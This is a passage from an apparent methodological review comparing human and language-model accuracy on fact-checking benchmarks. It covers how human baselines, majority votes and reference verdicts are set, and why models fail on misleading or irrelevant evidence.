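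*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing knowledge by varying the age of the claims, people's schooling and their access to search. It used Chinese news claims, half from before GPT-4o's training data ended in November 2023 and half from after. On the older claims, GPT-4o scored 78%, ahead of every group of unaided people, from those with an elementary education (58%) to master's students (73%). On the newer claims it scored 71%, slightly behind the undergraduates and master's students, whose scores hardly changed.

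Each of those human scores comes from only three people, and GPT-4o's drop amounts to about five claims out of 70. The effect of a claim's age on the models is better established. Over the full dataset of about 20,000 claims, the models were on average seven points less accurate on claims from after their training. The students' steady scores don't suggest that the newer claims were harder.

Web search raised people's accuracy in every group in *CANDY*, by 7 to 13 points. This seems to contradict the American experiments, but *CANDY*'s claims came largely from websites that refute rumours, so a search could often find the answer. Many of the false articles that Aslett and colleagues used may never have had a published fact-check. If so, search helps when somebody has already checked the claim. Neither study tested this explanation by varying whether a refutation was available.

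People can be very good at searching under favourable conditions. In *CIVI* (2026), a test of civic information, five people with unlimited time and free use of search engines answered 92.7% of 150 questions correctly. The best of ten models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 77.3% of them correctly with a search tool. Time, motivation or skill at choosing sources could each explain the human lead, and the comparison can't show which did. Results from five attentive people are also weak evidence of how a hurried reader would do.

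Expertise helps people, though the evidence is correlational. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 participants to judge news texts and found a moderate correlation of 0.35 between self-reported expertise and accuracy. They also report that accuracy fell after about 30 texts, which they attribute to fatigue. Participants made 2,318 judgments in total, or about two each on average, so that finding must depend on the small minority who judged more than 30. If it holds, a long test would put people at a disadvantage against a model that judges every item in a fresh prompt.

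Topic makes less difference than it first appears to. In *CANDY*, a selection of models averaged 83% accuracy on claims about culture and 69% on claims about disasters. But 79% of the culture claims were true, so always answering "true" would have done nearly as well. Pfänder and Altay found that people were only slightly worse at telling true from false in political news than in news about Covid-19, and the difference was at the edge of statistical significance. None of these comparisons shows people doing better on one topic and models on another.

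Political loyalty has a clearer effect, at least on people. In 31 of the samples that Pfänder and Altay combined, participants rated headlines that favoured their own side and headlines that favoured the other. They told true from false about equally well for both, but were much more sceptical of headlines that favoured the other side, by 0.78 standard deviations. A partisan reader who rejects a claim that helps the opposing party could therefore look resistant to misinformation if the claim is false, and stubborn if it is true. The studies here that compared people with models did not vary political loyalty, so we can only guess that models benefit from having no party.

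There is better evidence that models can ignore an irrelevant label. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people and three models, including GPT-5.2, to rate the logic of online comments, and told some raters whether a human, an AI or a combination of the two had written them. The paper reports that the labels biased people's judgments more than the models'. Ignoring the label is right in this task, because who wrote a comment doesn't affect whether its logic is sound. It would be a weakness when deciding whether to believe a stranger's report, because the identity of the source is part of the evidence.

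## How a human baseline is set

A human baseline comes only from people who take the test, so that researchers can compare their scores with a model's. People also do two other jobs in benchmarks. They supply the reference verdicts, as PolitiFact's journalists did for RAGuard, and they check that the items are sound, for example by judging a sample and seeing whether they agree.

The rate at which annotators agree is not a human baseline for accuracy, because they can agree on a wrong verdict. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had three annotators judge the same 50 claims against search results for *VeriScore*, a method for scoring the factual accuracy of long answers. All three agreed on 82% of the claims, which shows that people can apply the instructions fairly consistently.

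The human baseline for SQuAD 1.1, a reading test, came from scoring one person's answer to each question against answers from at least two other people. A person could lose points just by marking a slightly longer phrase in the passage than the others did.

### Who takes the test, and under what conditions

By 2023, the best models scored above the human baseline on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines where such baselines came from. Four of the tasks show how much the procedures varied.

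| Task | Who took it | Test items they saw | How their answers became one score | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in Context: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | Four annotators | 300 of 1,400 | Average | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC: questions about a paragraph | Four native speakers | All 166 | Majority vote | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | Workers who scored at least 65% in practice | 500 of 3,000 | Majority of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
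| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | Workers at or above the median in practice | 100, about 3% of the test | Majority of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |

"People" means a typical annotator in the top row and a committee in the others. The BoolQ committee was drawn from the better half of the applicants and answered so few questions that the 95% interval for its score runs from about 81% to 94%, which includes the best model's score.

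Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no adequate basis for claiming either that models had superhuman language understanding or that people were still better. The models in the table are long out of date, but the criticism applies to any human baseline score reported without a description of the people tested.

In fact-checking, the right group to compare with a model depends on the question. A comparison with ordinary readers can show whether people would do better to trust a chatbot than their own judgment. A comparison with doctors on medical claims can show whether the model makes mistakes that subject knowledge would prevent. Professional fact-checkers make sense if a newsroom is considering giving some of their work to a model. They are less suitable when other professionals set the reference verdicts, because their score then partly measures whether they share those colleagues'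 habits.

Volunteers' verdicts can come close to those of professionals. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compares the volunteers who write Community Notes with users who cite professional fact-checks. The two groups' majority verdicts matched on 80.2% of the posts that both had checked, with more agreement on misleading posts than on others. But the volunteers had chosen those posts and could research them first, so 80.2% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary readers would be right if they had to pick a verdict from a single document.

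Instructions also affect how well experts agree. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots' answers about the news, experts sorted cited sources into types such as "scholarly" and "journalistic". Their agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect, after the researchers refined the guidelines. New experts using the final version reached 0.83. On whether a state controlled the outlet, however, agreement was 0.93 in the original set and 0.69 with the new experts. Guidelines may work less well for people who did not help develop them.

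Pay in the tests that Declerck and colleagues reviewed ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. They suggest that low pay held down some human scores. This is plausible but untested, because nobody compared different pay rates on the same task. They also suspect that pay contributed to the errors in MultiRC, where people got 18.2% wrong and the pay rate is unknown. But MultiRC's answer key has faults too. For one question about what changes an object's motion, it marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect, so a reader who judges both answers the same way gets one wrong, whatever the pay.

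Time limits can be tight. SQuAD 1.1's creators advised workers to finish five questions in two minutes. But more time helps only if there is more evidence to find. Song and colleagues took 15 claims that their annotators had called inconclusive and read the full web pages behind the search results. This confirmed one claim. Two were too vague to check, and further searching on the other 12 found only weak evidence against one of them.

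Access to search changes what a human baseline measures. In *CANDY*, the Chinese study, the same people did better when they could search, which gives two baselines. The score without search is the fairer comparison for a model that answers from memory, and the score with search is fairer for a model that can search.

### An average, the best person or a vote

Suppose five readers judge a claim independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

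10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three readers, or which four, are right. The vote therefore scores 84%, although no reader scores above 70%. A model that scored 78% would do better than the typical reader but worse than the panel, and a headline writer could truthfully report either result.

The calculation assumes that one reader's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, which is unlikely to be true when readers see the same misleading document. If the document gives each reader only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. In every case in the table below, the average reader scores 70%, but the difficulty is spread differently across the claims.

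| How hard the claims are | One reader | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Every reader has a 70% chance on every claim | 70% | 84% |
| 90% on half the claims, 50% on the other half | 70% | 75% |
| 90% on three-fifths of the claims, 40% on the rest | 70% | 72% |
| Everyone is right on 70% of the claims and wrong on the rest | 70% | 70% |

A test full of misleading evidence probably resembles the lower rows more than the top one. Its designers can't assume that a vote will add 14 points, and they can't work out the voters' individual accuracy from a published vote without the individual answers. They also need a rule for split votes if readers can answer "not enough information". Song and colleagues counted a claim as inconclusive when their three annotators gave three different answers.

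Researchers could also run a model five times and take the most common verdict. The gain would probably be small if the runs shared most of their mistakes. Still, comparing the combined verdict of five people with a single run of a model mixes up the difference between people and models with the difference between five attempts and one.

The best person's score can overstate their skill, because much of their lead on a short test may be luck. If ten equally good readers each have a 70% chance of judging each of 20 claims correctly, the highest score among them will average about 85%. Testing the top scorer again on new claims would show how much of the lead was skill.

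### Errors in the reference verdict

A reference verdict is itself a measurement and can be wrong. Suppose it is wrong on a share *e* of true-or-false claims, and a reader who is right with probability *a* makes mistakes unrelated to those errors. The reader's expected score is:

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong (*e* = 10%), a perfect reader scores 90%, a reader who is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one who is right 70% of the time scores 66%. Random errors in the key therefore lower good scores and shrink the gap between readers, which falls from 20 points to 16 for the last two.

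Errors in an answer key are more harmful when only one side, the people or the models, shares them. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key gives "yes" to the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. A person who reads the passage correctly is marked wrong. Declerck and colleagues point out that a model trained on similar items can learn accidental patterns that lead to the expected answer. In fact-checking, a model that has seen a published verdict in training can repeat it even when it is wrong, while a person working from the evidence would lose the point.

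Professional verdicts make a better answer key if independent professionals agree. Chloe Lim found 77 statements that both PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker had rated. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Fact checking*, the ratings were identical for 49 statements and close for another 22, which it describes as about 92% agreement. If only identical ratings count, agreement is 64%. Lim's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 and concludes that there was "little agreement".

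A larger comparison ran into the same question of what counts as agreeing. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, matched 749 claims that Snopes had checked with claims that PolitiFact had checked. The ratings were the same for 69.6% of them. The researchers then read the 228 pairs that differed:

- In 98, the two organisations' rating systems didn't line up. Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire" that PolitiFact lacks.
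- In 59, the checkers had focused on different things. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise "False". PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False", because their office budgets had gone up.
- In 57, the claims were similar but differed in a key detail.

Most of the remaining pairs differed because the checks took place at different times, and Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction. That count depends on their judgment of why each pair differed, but it suggests that the two organisations seldom disagree about the facts. The differences are a bigger problem for someone building a benchmark from the organisations' labels, because software that copies a label doesn't copy the explanation for it.

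### Turning six ratings into two

PolitiFact rates claims "true", "mostly true", "half true", "mostly false", "false" or "pants on fire". Reducing this scale to two verdicts removes some small differences, such as the one over congressional pay, but can exaggerate others. If one checker rates a claim "half true" and another rates it "mostly false", they are one step apart, but a benchmark that divides the scale between those ratings would record opposite verdicts.

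Agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact rose only a little, from 69.6% to 74.2%, when Lee and colleagues merged "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false". *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect for statements Donald Trump made as president. The *Washington Post* and PolitiFact agreed moderately on how deceptive a statement was and almost completely on whether it was deceptive at all.

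The near-complete agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both organisations had already found fault with nearly every statement in the sample. The *Post*'s database held only false or misleading statements, and the main comparison used only statements that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse. A word-for-word search of the *Post*'s list for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true" was a better test for contradictions, but it could miss statements the two had transcribed differently.

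RAGuard leaves out the middle ratings instead of merging them. This probably makes its answer key more reliable, since Lim found that the two organisations agreed more often on obvious truths and falsehoods than on statements in between. However, it also means that the human and model scores don't measure how well either handles half-truths.

Published fact-checks may also overstate how well professionals agree, because organisations can drop claims they can't settle. Agreement looks lower when researchers choose the items, as it did among the professionals who judged fresh news articles for Aslett and colleagues. Allen and colleagues got a similar result in 2021, according to The Washington Stand, a partisan outlet. Their three fact-checkers were unanimous on 49.3% of 207 articles, with an agreement score of 0.38. Having several professionals judge each claim therefore matters more for a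 benchmark of recent, unsettled claims than for one of old rumours.

### Why annotators disagree

Song and colleagues looked at the nine claims, out of 50, on which their annotators had split. They found four sources of disagreement:

- An annotator had made a mistake, such as misreading a name.
- The claim or the evidence had more than one reading, for example because one said "can" and the other "could".
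- The claim was long and complex.
- The evidence supported the claim only indirectly, and an annotator had missed the connection.

Only the misread name is clearly a careless mistake. More careful annotators might also have handled the long claims and the indirect evidence, but care alone wouldn't settle whether evidence that says "could" supports a claim that says "can". Nine claims are enough to show that these causes exist, but not how common each one is.

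Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model that separates such causes. It treats an annotator's tendency to give the correct label as a sum:

*μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

Here *μ*ⱼ is the true label of item *j*, and *β*ⱼ is how hard or ambiguous the item is for everyone. The term *ρ*ᵢ covers annotator *i*'s lasting habits and knowledge, and *σ*ᵢⱼₜ covers passing influences on occasion *t*, such as tiredness. Chew and colleagues illustrate the terms with invented fact-checks. An annotator without medical training may say "false" every time to the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, which is an example of *ρ*ᵢ. If an annotator says "true" one day and "false" the next to the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, the cause is probably a lapse, which falls under *σ*ᵢⱼₜ.

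That version assumes one true label per item. When an item has several defensible readings, the model replaces *μ*ⱼ with *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ, where *δ*ᵢⱼ describes how annotator *i* understands item *j*. Telling *δ*ᵢⱼ apart from a mistake takes more than one round of answers, so Chew and colleagues used an existing dataset of 500 sentence pairs, in which four annotators had decided whether one sentence followed from the other and explained why. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

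The odds that an annotator's label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on clear ones. For a typical annotator, the estimates imply a chance of roughly 6% on a clear item and 35% on an ambiguous one. Part of this difference arises because the researchers used the same annotations to identify the ambiguous items. More tellingly, annotators were less likely to reject their own earlier labels on ambiguous items than on clear ones, so many of the departures from the consensus were evidently interpretations they still stood by.

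Chew and colleagues conclude that several truths fit this dataset better than one, but the evidence is mixed. In the analysis of who accepted whose labels, which had only four reviewers, differences between items were almost as large as differences between reviewers. The researchers acknowledge that annotators who agree with each other may share a bad shortcut instead of a legitimate reading. Nobody has yet applied the full method to fact-checking, where more items may have a single right answer.

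### When a model's error may be defensible

Some verdicts are wrong only because of a benchmark's conventions. The fact-checking experts in NewsBench answer "false" only if evidence clearly contradicts a claim, and "true" otherwise, even if the claim is ambiguous or people legitimately disagree about it. VeriScore instead combines inconclusive claims with contradicted ones under the label "unsupported". The choice matters a great deal in VeriScore, where annotators found 42% of 320 claims inconclusive and only 3% contradicted. A model that judged all the inconclusive claims unsupported would be right under VeriScore's rule and wrong under NewsBench's. Unless the model has been told which rule applies, its score on those claims doesn't show how well it reads the evidence.

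A minority verdict can also be defensible because the claim is ambiguous, as in the *AmbiFC* skunk example. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that a claim is ambiguous, since a lone dissenter may have misread a name. A minority verdict is more credible if the person who gave it later confirms it, and if people who chose differently accept the reasoning. Researchers could put a model's minority verdicts through the same blind review before counting them as failures.

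### Reporting a baseline

Readers can judge a baseline only if its makers describe it, and documentation of AI tests is generally sparse. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined public reporting on 635 benchmarks and found that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they checked for. That figure covers all kinds of documentation, not just descriptions of human baselines.

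*STREAM (ChemBio)* is more specific about baselines, setting a minimum for each item and a higher standard for full credit. It was written for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of its baseline items suit fact-checking with small changes.

| What STREAM asks for | What that would mean in a fact-checking study |
|---|---|
| Number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and likely biases in the sample | The same, plus political leanings and whether anyone had worked on the dataset or seen the claims before |
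| Human scores with a measure of uncertainty, and a reason for choosing that statistic | Whether the score is an average, the best person's or a vote |
| Differences between the human test and the model's | Whether both had the same claims, documents, warnings and permitted verdicts |
| Time limit and resources | Whether people could search, and whether the results included answers written by AI |
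| Incentives and time actually spent | Whether pay depended on correct verdicts, and whether anyone rushed |
| Agreement between human graders | Agreement between the people who set the reference verdicts |

The last row extends the STREAM standard beyond its scope, which covers graders only when people mark open-ended answers. A program can mark answers of "true" or "false", but in fact-checking the difficult judgment comes earlier, when someone decides what the right verdict is.

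RAGuard would do poorly on the first row because it describes its four annotators inconsistently. STREAM also allows tests without a baseline if the developer explains why there isn't one and offers another point of comparison.

Two of STREAM's assumptions don't carry over to tests of misinformation resistance. STREAM treats experts as usually the most informative comparison because the worry is that a model could replace scarce expertise, but ordinary readers may matter more for a chatbot that the public uses. STREAM also warns that poorly motivated participants can make a model look more dangerous than it is. In a misinformation-resistance task, a low human score instead makes the model look safer to rely on.

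STREAM grades only the description of a test, so a developer could earn full credit for a thorough account of a weak baseline. Its baseline items also omit one of Declerck and colleagues' recommendations, to publish each person's answers. With those answers, anyone could calculate the average, the best score and the vote, and re-mark everyone if a reference verdict turned out to be wrong.

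## What human answers and reasons show about why a model fails

When researchers publish every answer, anyone can compare a person's and a model's verdicts on the same claim. The two verdicts can form four patterns, each of which suggests where to look for the cause of an error.

| People | Model | Where to look first | What could defeat that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The model, its prompt or the software around it | The people already knew the answer, or guessed |
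| Wrong | Wrong | Weak evidence, a bad reference verdict or a shared bias | The two made unrelated mistakes |
| Wrong | Right | The people's lack of knowledge, or loyalty to a side | The model memorised the fact-check, or leans towards that verdict |
| Right | Right | The reasons, which may still differ | A sound reason, badly explained |

If people answer an item correctly, that shows the item is solvable, but not that bad reasoning caused a model to fail it. Zeng and colleagues use their human study to check that models fail on RAGuard because they reason badly and not because the task is impossible. According to the paper's main text, two of the four annotators were experts with PhD-level training in neighbouring fields, and their accuracy was high with or without the documents, so they may have already known many of the answers.

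A system can also fail because of the code around the model. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence put the share at 8.2%, 10% and 10.9%. Three models rejected the claim, as AVeriTeC's annotators had, but a more elaborate system using one of those models gave no verdict. The model had read the figures correctly, but a rule in the code blocked the comparison because the claim didn't specify a time period.

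Chance also produces claims that people get right and a model gets wrong. If people are right on 80% of claims, a model is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated, this will happen on about 15 claims out of 64. Running the model again would reveal some of these chance errors. When Pavlíček and colleagues asked one model about each of 300 claims five times, changing only the order of the passages, it gave the same verdict all five times on only 200.

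When people and a model are both wrong, the item itself may be faulty. For example, RAGuard includes an undated claim that Barack Obama had never gone to Israel. A person and a model that both rejected it because of his 2013 visit would be marked wrong. But a convincing forgery could also mislead both, so someone has to check the reference verdict against other evidence.

Asking a second model is a poor substitute for that check. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Gemma model from Google were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

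If people are wrong and the model is right, the people may have known less. In *CANDY*, GPT-4o beat people with an elementary education by about 20 points on claims from before its training data ended, so it must have been right on many claims that they got wrong. However, it may have seen some of the published fact-checks in training. Loyalty can also lead people to the wrong answer. A Harwick resident who has campaigned against the council might reject its annual report despite understanding the figures. Testing the same person on a claim that embarrasses the council's opponents would help show whether loyalty or ignorance caused the mistake.

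A correct verdict can rest on a bad argument. In an earlier experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues' elaborate system corrected three of a model's verdicts on 100 claims. When they read the system's reasoning, they found that two of the three corrections relied on faulty arguments.

### How fact-checkers read, and how to test each step

For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and judge it by features such as its logo and domain name. The fact-checkers soon opened new browser tabs to find out who was behind the site, a habit the researchers called lateral reading.

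One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, with the American College of Pediatricians, a far smaller group that had broken away from it. Both groups' websites look official, so readers can easily miss the difference unless they check other sites. The study was small, but it shows that a test can leave out the chance to check other sources. A model that receives a Reddit post as plain text cannot visit other sites or look up the author.

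A wrong verdict doesn't show which step of the judgment failed, so each test below changes one step and keeps the others as constant as possible.

| Step | What a careful checker does | Test of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | Searches beyond the original page, in several wordings | Compare its verdicts after its own search with its verdicts on documents that people selected |
| Judging relevance | Sets aside pages about another period, person or quantity | Add an unrelated document and see whether the verdict changes |
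| Judging the source | Finds out who published the page and why | Keep the text the same and change the named publisher |
| Combining evidence | Compares sources and checks whether they share an origin | Add a second report that merely copies the first, then an independent one |
| Giving the verdict | Decides whether the evidence is enough | State what the evidence establishes and ask only for the verdict |

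People can take the same tests. If they also fail when someone adds an unrelated document, for example, the difficulty isn't peculiar to models.

### Access to information or reasoning

Two studies based on PolitiFact's verdicts reach different conclusions about why models fail. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context* (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims, comparing memory, web search and selected evidence. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or say that they lacked information. The researchers scored them by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings.

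Without documents, the standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best result was a rise from 0.27 to 0.90, according to Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The researchers concluded that models mainly lack access to the right information and can reason well enough once they have it.

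The experiment supports the point about access better than the point about reasoning. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* explains that every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The summary for the claim being checked was among the first three results 96% of the time, so a model could score well by recognising the right summary and copying its rating. Removing the verdicts would better test whether the model could reach the rating from the evidence.

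The smallest Llama model gained only 0.26 when its prompt included the rating. The standard models started at 0.3 or below, so it can't have finished much above 0.56. Lack of access to the rating can't explain most of its remaining errors.

Zeng and colleagues instead blame the way models reason about misleading text. A reader given one of their misleading posts has to recognise that it is irrelevant or unreliable and then fall back on other knowledge, whereas a reader given a clean PolitiFact summary has to match it to the claim and accept what it says. A model could be good at using clean summaries and bad at handling misleading posts, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

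RAGuard's figures suggest that failure to judge relevance is a large part of the problem. GPT-4o's accuracy was 67.33% without documents and 53.22% across all the documents linked to the claims. Only 11% of those documents are misleading. If GPT-4o saw them one at a time in that proportion, it must have averaged about 54% on the others, most of which are unrelated to the claim. The same calculation gives 55% for Claude 3.5, about 20 points below its score without documents. These are rough estimates, because claims with more documents count more heavily. Still, a model that ignored unrelated documents should have stayed close to its score without documents.

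Zeng and colleagues also tried Corrective RAG, a method that scores documents for relevance and searches the web when its confidence is low. Llama 2 scored 50.57% without documents and 37.24% with this method. They don't report its score with the same documents uncorrected, so it is unclear whether the correction helped or hurt. A relevance filter would still let through a misleading post that is on topic.

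Blaming a model's failures on "reasoning" is also too broad, because thinking for longer can't reveal who wrote a post or supply a figure that the model never learned. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, fell from 63.67% to 33.39% on RAGuard's misleading posts. Without documents, reasoning models in the PolitiFact study scored on average only 0.06 higher than standard ones.

### Fixed evidence for every model

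Pavlíček and colleagues removed the search step. They chose 300 AVeriTeC claims and, for each one, gave every model the same set of passages, usually eight. The sets mixed the annotators' answers about the claim with answers written for other claims on related topics. The sample had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted, 45 with not enough evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence.

In the table, a firm verdict is any verdict except "not enough evidence", and the sizes are in billions of parameters.

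| Model or method | Correct out of 300 | Firm verdicts | Share of firm verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5, 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Qwen 9B, majority of five runs | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Qwen 9B in several roles | 164 | 166 | 78% |

The larger Qwen model got 30 fewer claims right than the smaller one. It gave fewer firm verdicts, but these were correct slightly more often than the smaller model's, so there is little sign that it interpreted the evidence less accurately.

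One claim said that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque had received eight months in jail. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The annotators and the smaller Qwen model accepted it as support, while the larger Qwen model and Gemma answered "not enough evidence" because the names were missing. The second answer was defensible because the prompt had asked for evidence of the whole claim. The disagreement was about how much proof a verdict needs. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt with the smaller model, which may have given that model an advantage.

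The multi-role system was meant to make the reading more careful. Two roles quoted passages for or against the claim. Software checked that the quotations were real, and an auditor judged what each one showed without knowing which side it was meant to help. The software then worked out a verdict. On its own, the system did worse than a single run of the same model because it gave no verdict on 132 claims, 63 of which the single run had got right. Using the system's verdict where it reached one and the model's verdict elsewhere raised the number of correct verdicts to 195, almost the same as the majority of five runs, with similar resources.

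Replacing the auditor with a model of a different size changed whether the verdict was correct for about twice as many claims as replacing the models that proposed the quotations. So in this system, deciding what a quotation shows mattered more than choosing the quotation. A larger auditor didn't make the verdicts more reliable.

In a second test, the researchers withheld the annotators' answers and left the models with only passages written for other claims. The smaller Qwen model still gave 43 firm verdicts and the larger one 21. Most matched the reference verdicts, so the models may have remembered the claims, or some of the passages may have been informative.

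In at least one case, the system with several roles relied on an irrelevant passage. To refute the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, it quoted a passage that mentioned a prank website called React 365, and its auditor agreed. Checking quotations couldn't catch the mistake because the quotation was genuine.

The experiment helps locate the models' errors, but it can't show whether ordinary readers would have avoided them, because no separate group of people judged these packets.

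### Flawed explanations in CANDY

For *CANDY*, Guo and colleagues also asked eleven models to explain their verdicts. Annotators compared 22,000 explanations with the published evidence and found flaws in 4,891, which they sorted into seven kinds.

| Flaw | Example | Number | Number with a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented support | Citing a police report about a crime that never happened | 1,703 | 132 (8%) |
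| Wrong facts | Saying that China will host the 2026 World Cup | 1,340 | 71 (5%) |
| Overgeneralising | Believing in a tenfold gain in battery life because technology advances quickly | 716 | 58 (8%) |
| Too little information | Saying only that there is no conclusive evidence | 451 | 27 (6%) |
| Misreading the claim | Ignoring the condition "in the case of bacterial infection" | 362 | 68 (19%) |
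| Self-contradiction | Counting 2009 to 2018 as eight years | 314 | 72 (23%) |
| Ignoring the instructions | Writing about something other than the fact-check | 5 | 0 |

Models rarely reached the correct verdict when they invented support or got facts wrong, but they still reached it about a fifth of the time when they misread the claim or contradicted themselves. Checking only the verdicts would miss the faulty reasoning in these cases.

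Guo and colleagues' counts show that 91.2% of the flawed explanations came with wrong verdicts and 8.8% with correct ones. Their paper misstates these figures as the shares of wrong and correct verdicts that had flawed explanations. If the models judged roughly three-quarters of the claims correctly, as they did in the main test, only about 2.6% of their correct verdicts had an explanation that the annotators called flawed.

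The link between flaws and wrong verdicts also doesn't show that the flaws caused the errors. Any explanation that defends a wrong verdict is likely to contradict the published evidence, whatever led the model to that verdict. Changing the prompt gives better evidence about causes. When the researchers turned claims that had caused errors into questions, GPT-4o's rate of invented support fell to 14%, which suggests the model had tended to go along with whatever a claim asserted. But some of the improvement may be due to chance, because the researchers retested claims the model had already gotten wrong.

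In the human study in *CANDY*, some participants could consult GPT-4o. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Older" claims date from before the end of the model's training data, and "newer" claims date from after it.

| Participants' education | Older claims, alone | Older claims, with GPT-4o | Newer claims, alone | Newer claims, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 58.3 | 79.3 | 61.7 | 74.3 |
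| Middle school | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.3 | 77.7 |
| Undergraduate | 71.7 | 84.7 | 72.3 | 78.7 |
| Master's | 73.0 | 85.0 | 72.7 | 82.7 |

People who copied GPT-4o's answers would have scored 78% on the older claims and 71% on the newer ones, but every assisted group did better. Participants apparently rejected some of its mistakes, so they must have known or noticed things it had missed. However, the groups were very small, and different people took part with and without help, so gaps of a few points may not be meaningful.

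Web search was slightly ahead of help from GPT-4o for master's students on the older claims and for undergraduates on the newer ones, although the researchers say that GPT-4o's help consistently beat search.

### One briefing for people and a model

How people and a model respond to the same help may show what each was missing. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) wrote a briefing on 13 groups of persuasion tactics, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. It explained how common each group was and which tactics tended to appear together. It also reminded readers that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false.

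The test used claims about events after October 2023, when GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims, and the 40 true ones came from news outlets and official sources. GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7 while playing various American adults. In a separate experiment, 749 real American adults each rated 20 of the claims, with or without one of several briefings. The main measure of discernment was the average rating of true claims minus that of false ones.

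The full briefing widened GPT-4o-mini's gap by 1.29 points, from 0.77 to 2.06. It widened people's gap by only 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. On claims that people called unfamiliar, their gap widened by 0.42 points, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.80.

Without a briefing, people ranked a randomly chosen true claim above a false one about 76% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o-mini. With the briefing, both reached about 80%. Perhaps people improved less because they were already using many of the cues that the model had neglected, but the experiment didn't test this.

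The briefing contained no facts about the individual claims, so missing facts can't fully explain the model's poor first score. But a machine wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from human sources, so part of the gain may reflect better recognition of machine-written text.

The task also differed slightly between people and the model. The model had to list the tactics in each claim before rating it, while people practised on three claims beforehand and explained each rating in their own words. Listing the tactics first may account for some of the model's larger gain.

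The reminder about persuasive wording mattered for a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims it reported having no factual knowledge about, its gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 when it learned about the tactics without the reminder, because it became more suspicious of true claims. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96. The model needed help both with noticing persuasion and with judging how much it should count.

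### Stated reasons and actual causes

People's explanations don't necessarily show how they reached their answers. After the full briefing, people named one of the taught tactics in 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, up from 1.3% with no briefing. Guo, Ye and colleagues take this increase as a sign that people used what they had learned. But in the other 96% or so of explanations, people may have used other cues or responded to a tactic without mentioning it.

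People can be unaware of what influenced them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977). The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason.

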